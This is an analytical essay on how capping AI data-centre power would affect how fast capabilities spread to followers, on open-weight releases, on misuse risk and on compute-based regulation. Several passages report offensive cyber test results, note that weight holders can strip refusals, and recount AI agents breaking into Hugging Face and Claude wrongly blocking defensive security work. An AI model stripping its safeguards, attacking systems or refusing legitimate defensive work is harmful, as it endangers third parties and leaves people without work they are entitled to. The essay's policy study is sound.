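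A cap would also make it harder for new companies to join the largest developers. SpaceX, which now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, became one of the five largest users of AI compute by building data centres very quickly. Under a cap, another company could follow it only by buying existing sites.

A large stock of chips also lets a company run many copies of its best model. Suppose half of OpenAI's chips ran a model with 104 billion active parameters, the same as K3, at a tenth of their peak speed. Each chip would produce nearly 1,000 tokens a second, enough for about 19 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. The company could then run some 17 million copies, while a follower with 10,000 of the same chips could run 190,000. If a new method doubled the number of copies per chip, the leader would gain 87 times as many extra copies as the follower. A cap would reduce this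 advantage only by letting the follower catch up in number of chips.

Some of these copies could do AI research. Frontier developers can use a new model for this work before anyone else has it. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains from this as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected them to grow within a few years. It warned that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed fixed.

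Suppose that, in the earlier example, AI researchers raise the capped leader's rate of algorithmic progress from threefold to fourfold a year, and the leader keeps every new method secret. The leader reaches the capability after 1.4 years instead of 1.7, while the follower still takes 4.4 years. The lag grows only because the leader gets there sooner. If the methods leaked, the follower would get the capability sooner too.

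A cap would also limit how much AI systems that do research could achieve, because they would compete for electricity with the experiments they propose. A model that produces ten times as many ideas is much less useful to a company that can't test them. The advantage of having these systems would be greatest in work that needs little computing to check, such as writing software or finding errors in proofs.

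### Secret methods

A cap would lengthen the lead a company gets from each secret method. Suppose a company discovers a method that lets it do the same work with a third of the compute, and a rival has the same number of chips but not the method. If both companies' effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the uncapped example, the rival is ln(3)/ln(12) years, or 5.3 months, behind. At the capped rate of 4.2-fold a year, it is 9.2 months behind.

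The company would therefore have more reason to guard the method, and its rivals would have more reason to hire the people who know it. Researchers move from leaders to followers, for example from OpenAI to Mistral AI in France, and also the other way. Lambert writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that employees discuss their companies' latest technical secrets with friends after work. Chinese laboratories share ideas more deliberately, by publishing and building on one another's models. Lambert thinks this could help a breakthrough spread among them much faster, though he is unsure how much it will matter.

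Most of the informal exchange in Silicon Valley is probably among people at well-funded companies. A secret could spread quickly among the leading companies and still take a long time to reach a university or a small company abroad, whereas publication would make it available to everyone at once.

Results in the secret sauce study hint that shared progress has already slowed. Nearly all of the 7.5-fold gain had appeared by the period from October 2023 to June 2024, and the estimate for the following nine months is no higher. This may be because developers started publishing less, but they were also turning to reasoning models, which the study excludes. The study could also have missed a moderate gain because its margins of error are wide.

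### Withheld models

A leading developer can also decide who may use its models. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, a month after pausing it because it had triggered safety protocols. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a version introduced in November that was trained to find security flaws and show that attackers could exploit them.

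OpenAI at first released GPT-6 Cyber only to some of the customers it had approved for work such as testing networks by attacking them, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI had already divided Daybreak, its programme for security teams, into two tiers, with a stronger model in the higher one, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber succeeded in 48.5% of attempts on a test of exploiting known flaws, up from 32.1% for its predecessor, and helped develop attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, but outsiders have verified little of this.

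Anthropic's Glasswing programme similarly gives vetted users capabilities that its public models may block. If Cloutier and colleagues assumed the right training date for Claude Mythos, the company also had that model for nearly four months before it offered the public a comparable one.

Withholding a model keeps followers from learning from its outputs, but they can still develop the same skill themselves. GPT-6 Cyber is a further-trained version of Astra. A follower with suitable training tasks and an open-weight model as strong as Astra could try to train its own specialist. The restriction would then delay the follower by the time this extra training takes, and perhaps longer if the tasks are hard to build.

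OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber because of its potential for harm. Under a power cap, the shortage of capacity described earlier would also give companies a commercial reason to restrict models, since a company could charge a few large customers a high price while keeping competitors from using the model.

### Will companies keep publishing weights?

Secrecy and restricted access matter less if another company publishes an equally good model. Companies have several reasons to do so. Epoch AI notes that in 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models protect users' privacy, become safer through outside scrutiny and improve as others work on them. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 he also wrote that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and presented Meta's open models as a challenge to DeepSeek and Moonshot. Competitors' open models can also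 pressure a company to open its own. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1.

Meta's own behaviour has been less consistent. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights, and The Decoder pointed to Meta's need to earn back its enormous spending on AI as a reason. In October, Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version, Muse Spark Open. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the model can run on two high-end Apple desktops.

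Meta kept its newest model, Muse Wonder, closed. NDTV Profit's *Meta AI* reports Meta's claim that the model, also from October, beats Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on some benchmarks. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as reasons for the company's approach. Outsiders received a version of Muse Spark about six months after the closed original, when Meta already had a better model to sell.

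The free version also comes with conditions (Chen 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Companies with annual revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement before they can sell access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Moonshot set the same threshold for K3. Such terms protect the developer's income, but they don't stop an individual, a university or a government from running the model, and someone who intends to break the law can ignore them.

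Alibaba has moved in the same direction. In August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba wanted a share of the revenue large companies earned from its next open-weight model. Three months later, it kept the weights of its new flagship closed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, describes this as a break from earlier Qwen flagships. But Epoch AI had noted in April that Alibaba had kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while publishing most of the others. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company promised smaller versions soon, and that Qwen is the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models.

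Both companies publish weights to attract users and developers, and both keep a model closed when they think it can compete with the best models. If a cap brought followers closer to the frontier, more of them would have a model worth selling, and they might stop publishing their strongest work, which would limit the spread of capabilities. Moonshot, however, published K3.1 Pro in November even though it claimed the model was almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

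A shortage of power could also encourage developers to release models. A company that can't serve all its customers loses little by letting some of them run a model on their own machines, with their own electricity. It would have the most reason to release small or older models, since it could sell access to the newest one at a high price.

Outsiders can get a capability if just one company that has it publishes its weights. Suppose four followers reach the same level at about the same time, and each independently has a 30% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. If each company's chance fell to 10%, the chance of at least one release would fall to 34%. The companies' decisions aren't independent, though, because they watch one another and several answer to the same government. A policy change in Beijing could end open releases from most of today's leading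 open-weight model families at once, while Meta and Amazon would still be free to publish their weights.

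## What does faster spread mean for misuse and for regulation?

The date of access, the lag and the number of actors affect the risk from a dangerous capability in different ways. If attackers need only a certain level of skill from a model, the danger starts when they can get such a model, however far ahead the leaders are by then. If defenders prepare with a stronger model, the lag determines how long they have. When there are more actors, a government has more of them to watch. Suppose each developer with a dangerous model has a 2% chance a year of letting it reach someone who will misuse it. The chance of at least one failure a year is about 10% with five such developers and 64% with fifty.

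### Later danger, less warning

In the earlier example, a cap on the leaders left the follower's date unchanged and shortened the lag from 3.4 years to 2.6 (case B). If the cap also slows algorithmic progress slightly, from threefold to 2.8-fold a year, it delays both developers but still shortens the lag, because the frontier developer gets the capability ten months later than without a cap and the follower only three or four months later.

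The table assumes that defenders need three years and start work when the capability first appears in a frontier model.

| Case | Defences ready (years) | Follower has the capability (years) | Time to spare (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No cap | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4 |
| B. Cap | 4.7 | 4.4 | −4 |
| B with slightly slower algorithms | 4.8 | 4.6 | −2 |
| C. Cap, faster efficiency gains | 4.4 | 3.5 | −12 |
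| D. Cap, slower efficiency gains | 5.4 | 6.9 | 18 |

In the third row, both developers get the capability later than in case A, but defenders finish two months late instead of four months early.

Defenders who can start today care only about the follower's date, and the cap brings that date forward only in case C. The cap's effect on defenders therefore depends largely on whether they need the stronger model. A government can stockpile masks or require laboratories to screen orders for synthetic DNA at any time, but a software company can't search its code with next year's model until that model exists.

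Measured lags are also much shorter than the ones in this example. The UK institute estimates a lag of four to seven months for hacking ability, so a three-year project that began only once a frontier model had the ability would finish too late with or without a cap.

### Using the interval

Pilz and colleagues advise governments to use the interval to prepare. Governments can require large developers to look for dangerous capabilities and report what they find, and can pay them to build defences with their stronger models. Some defences would need legal permission, for example to act inside sensitive networks. Others would intrude on privacy, since detecting AI-driven manipulation may mean reading private messages.

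This advice suits fields where a better model can protect against a weaker one. If a developer finds a software flaw before attackers do, one patch protects everyone who installs it. Even without a better model, a large developer can run more copies than an attacker. A power cap would make this more expensive, because the copies would use electricity that could serve paying customers. Many hospitals and utilities run old equipment that they rarely update, so even in computer security, a timely patch may do little good.

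Biological misuse is harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker predictor. A treatment also needs trials and factories, so a few more months before others gain the capability would help little. They suggest controlling physical inputs instead, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA, and expect that governments may have to stop some capabilities from spreading at all.

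In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer". She accepts that terrorists could one day use AI to cause a catastrophe, but argues against a proposal to keep dangerous models away from them indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards.

In her main argument, she separates two kinds of policy target. One is the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at the time, which will always need a great deal of compute. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which gets cheaper to achieve every year. She compares targeting a fixed capability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where building one takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with enough land, because ordinary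 soil contains traces of uranium.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though the need for enriched uranium creates a physical bottleneck. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controls on AI development and spread become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones.

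Toner would use the buffer for large-scale work, much of which needs no AI. Her examples include helping infrastructure operators improve their security, planning for recovery from attacks, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, and monitoring disease. This makes her approach more useful in biology than a plan that relies on stronger models. But it takes longer, and she admits the buffer may be too short.

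She proposes two ways to lengthen it. One is to delay wide availability a little, and she approves of the current practice of keeping frontier models private for a time. The other is to forecast capabilities earlier, so that work starts before the first model appears. Forecasting would be especially valuable under a cap that slowed only the leaders, because it could replace the months of warning the cap removed.

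Toner also worries that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Anyone with the weights could apply it, and defenders would have no buffer. Efficiency research makes such a discovery more likely, because it includes better ways to train and use existing models. She limits her argument to misuse by people and is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

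### What released models add to attacks

Government AI institutes now consider a major AI-assisted terrorist attack a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. Most of the recent evidence on open-weight models is about hacking. The browser part of the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 scored each model on how far it got towards exploiting each flaw, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the overall scores.

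GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, has done better in some tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports results from the security company Irregular and from Anthropic. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a brief report, gives a fourth comparison, by the testing company Vals.

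| Tester | Task | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | Exploiting browser flaws | Kimi K3: 32.2% | Leading US models: 76.2% on average |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks, completed at least once | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on different tests |
| Anthropic | Working attacks on software flaws, per attempt | GLM-5.3: 12% | Mythos: 14% |
| Vals | Attacks on simulated company networks | DeepSeek: 73% | OpenAI's restricted cyber model: 81% |

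The results conflict because the tests measured different skills. GLM-5.3 was almost level with Mythos at attacking single flaws but far behind Astra at multi-stage attacks, which fits the earlier finding that open-weight models lag most on long tasks. Anthropic also has an interest here, and one of its executives has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

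None of these tests measures how much harm a model would add in practice. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Criminals do use open models, though. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. We can't tell from this how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

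A model's price may matter as much as its capability to an attacker who can try many targets. At advertised prices, one long run of AISI's network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A thousand runs with V4-Pro would cost about as much as fourteen with Opus, although V4-Pro makes less progress in each run.

The evidence on biology is thinner and older. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described an experiment in which the company trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The modified model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. This is a stricter test than asking an unmodified model for help, but OpenAI was judging its own product. Even the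 larger gpt-oss model is also far smaller than K3, so the result is weak evidence about the flagships of late 2026.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that frontier models first matched experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and have since exceeded the experts' scores by up to 60%. If open-weight models trail by less than a year in these subjects too, the best of them have probably passed the 2024 level. But AISI warns against applying its results on hacking to other fields, and answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model would be better evidence. In 2025, Toner welcomed such trials by AI companies and judged that models able to help novices create known pathogens were already close enough to start preparing for.

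### What happens to safeguards

The developer of a closed model can limit misuse by banning suspicious customers, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and training it to refuse harmful requests. Once the weights are public, anyone who runs the model privately avoids the bans and filters. Only the trained refusals remain, and AISI says that people with the weights can often undo these easily.

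In recent tests, the models had few effective safeguards to remove. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the refusals hardly slowed the testers. K3 helped with the attacks in the joint test, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's requests.

Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, for example when they compress it to fit a smaller machine. Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that further training, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its skill.

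Some developers have begun to weaken their models' hacking skills before release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent did this with Hy4 and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A user would then have to teach the model the missing skills, which is probably harder than removing a refusal. The change also makes the models less useful to defenders, who use many of the same skills to find flaws in their own systems.

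### Should developers hold back weights?

The case for withholding model weights is that publishing them can't be undone and that developers can no longer monitor how the model is used. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found and banned customers who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Nobody could have done that if the customers had been running the model on their own machines.

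More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accept that the risks are real but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Their best example came the same month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude, but Claude's safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead.

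The case for open models is strongest in computer security, because thousands of organisations have to defend themselves and most will never qualify for a restricted-access programme. Low prices help these defenders as well as attackers. The case is weaker in biology, because relatively few laboratories develop vaccines and an AI developer could vet them one by one, while a single attacker with a private copy of a model might be enough to cause an epidemic. A developer could reasonably publish a model that is good at finding software flaws and withhold one that is equally good at virology.

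DeepSeek's new release policy draws this kind of distinction. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company will judge each model separately on hacking, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. The Chinese news site IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the three levels:

- DeepSeek may publish a model that is weaker than the best existing open-weight model.
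- If a model matches the best open-weight model but not the global frontier, DeepSeek must first test it without guardrails, reduce the risks and approve the release explicitly.
- If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can document a sufficient margin of safety.

Because the levels compare a model with its rivals, a model that is too strong to publish this year could be acceptable to publish next year. That makes sense for judging what one more release adds, but if several companies follow the same rule, each release makes the next one easier to justify. If a cap slowed the leaders, DeepSeek would be closer to the global frontier and more of its models would reach the third level, so a shorter lag could lead to fewer releases.

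The Chinese government may restrict releases too. In October, its commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks and said "world-leading" language models could face limits abroad. Such rules have to apply before publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are released, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

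The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* also defends open models on political grounds. It argues that limiting them endangers innovation and liberty more than the models endanger security, and that a variety of models makes it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. This is a good reason to want capable open models, but it doesn't show that every model should be open. Open weights also wouldn't remove the leaders' advantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* expects a few wealthy actors to hold most of any capability that can keep improving without limit in ways people care about. An open-weight model several months behind would give everyone else a weaker alternative.

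### Rules that count operations

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test it for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

Compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training starts. But as methods improve, models below a compute threshold gain capabilities that earlier models needed more compute to reach. By the rough estimates given earlier, OpenAI's o1 is above the EU's threshold and DeepSeek's R1 is below it, although R1 came close to o1 on many tests. Both models, along with Kimi K3, are below California's threshold.

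GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to pass 10^25 operations, according to Pilz and colleagues. The table shows how much compute a developer would need three years later to match a model of that size at the three rates of progress discussed earlier. It assumes that small developers get the full gain, though they may not.

| Annual efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | Time on 64 H100s |
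|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 200 days |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 | 25 days |
| 10-fold | 10^22 | 5 days |

Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same capability, but they would then face Toner's uranium problem. After three years at the fastest rate, they would be regulating anyone who could rent 64 chips for a week, including many universities, and most of the models covered would be harmless. Raising the threshold with the frontier would keep the number of regulated companies small, but it would no longer cover capabilities that have already spread.

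Regulators could test for dangerous capabilities directly, as DeepSeek plans to do with its own models. These tests apply regardless of how efficiently a model uses compute. But they need scarce experts, can miss abilities that appear only after further training, and take place after the developer has built the model. Regulators would still have to choose which of the many new models to test, and compute is one of the few criteria they could use.

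Most existing laws combine compute with something else. The European Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold on other grounds, such as capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold itself. But officials have to notice a model before they can designate it. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts small companies from those duties even if they have a dangerous model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered some models distilled from frontier models. That closes an obvious gap, but a regulator can rarely prove where a model's training data came from.

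Pilz and colleagues also propose that cloud companies check who rents large amounts of compute and watch for suspicious use. This could catch an attacker who needs many copies of a model, but not one who owns a single server. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* suggests that if capabilities spread widely, governments will need either the cooperation of many actors or controls built into the hardware. Hardware controls would require substantial new technology and political will.

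A power cap would make it easier to regulate the frontier by compute. Once training runs filled the capped sites, the leaders' largest runs would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, so a compute threshold set just below them would need little adjustment. The cap would not help rules aimed at a fixed capability. Followers would still need less compute to reach that capability every year, and a faster search for efficiency would make a threshold based on it outdated sooner.
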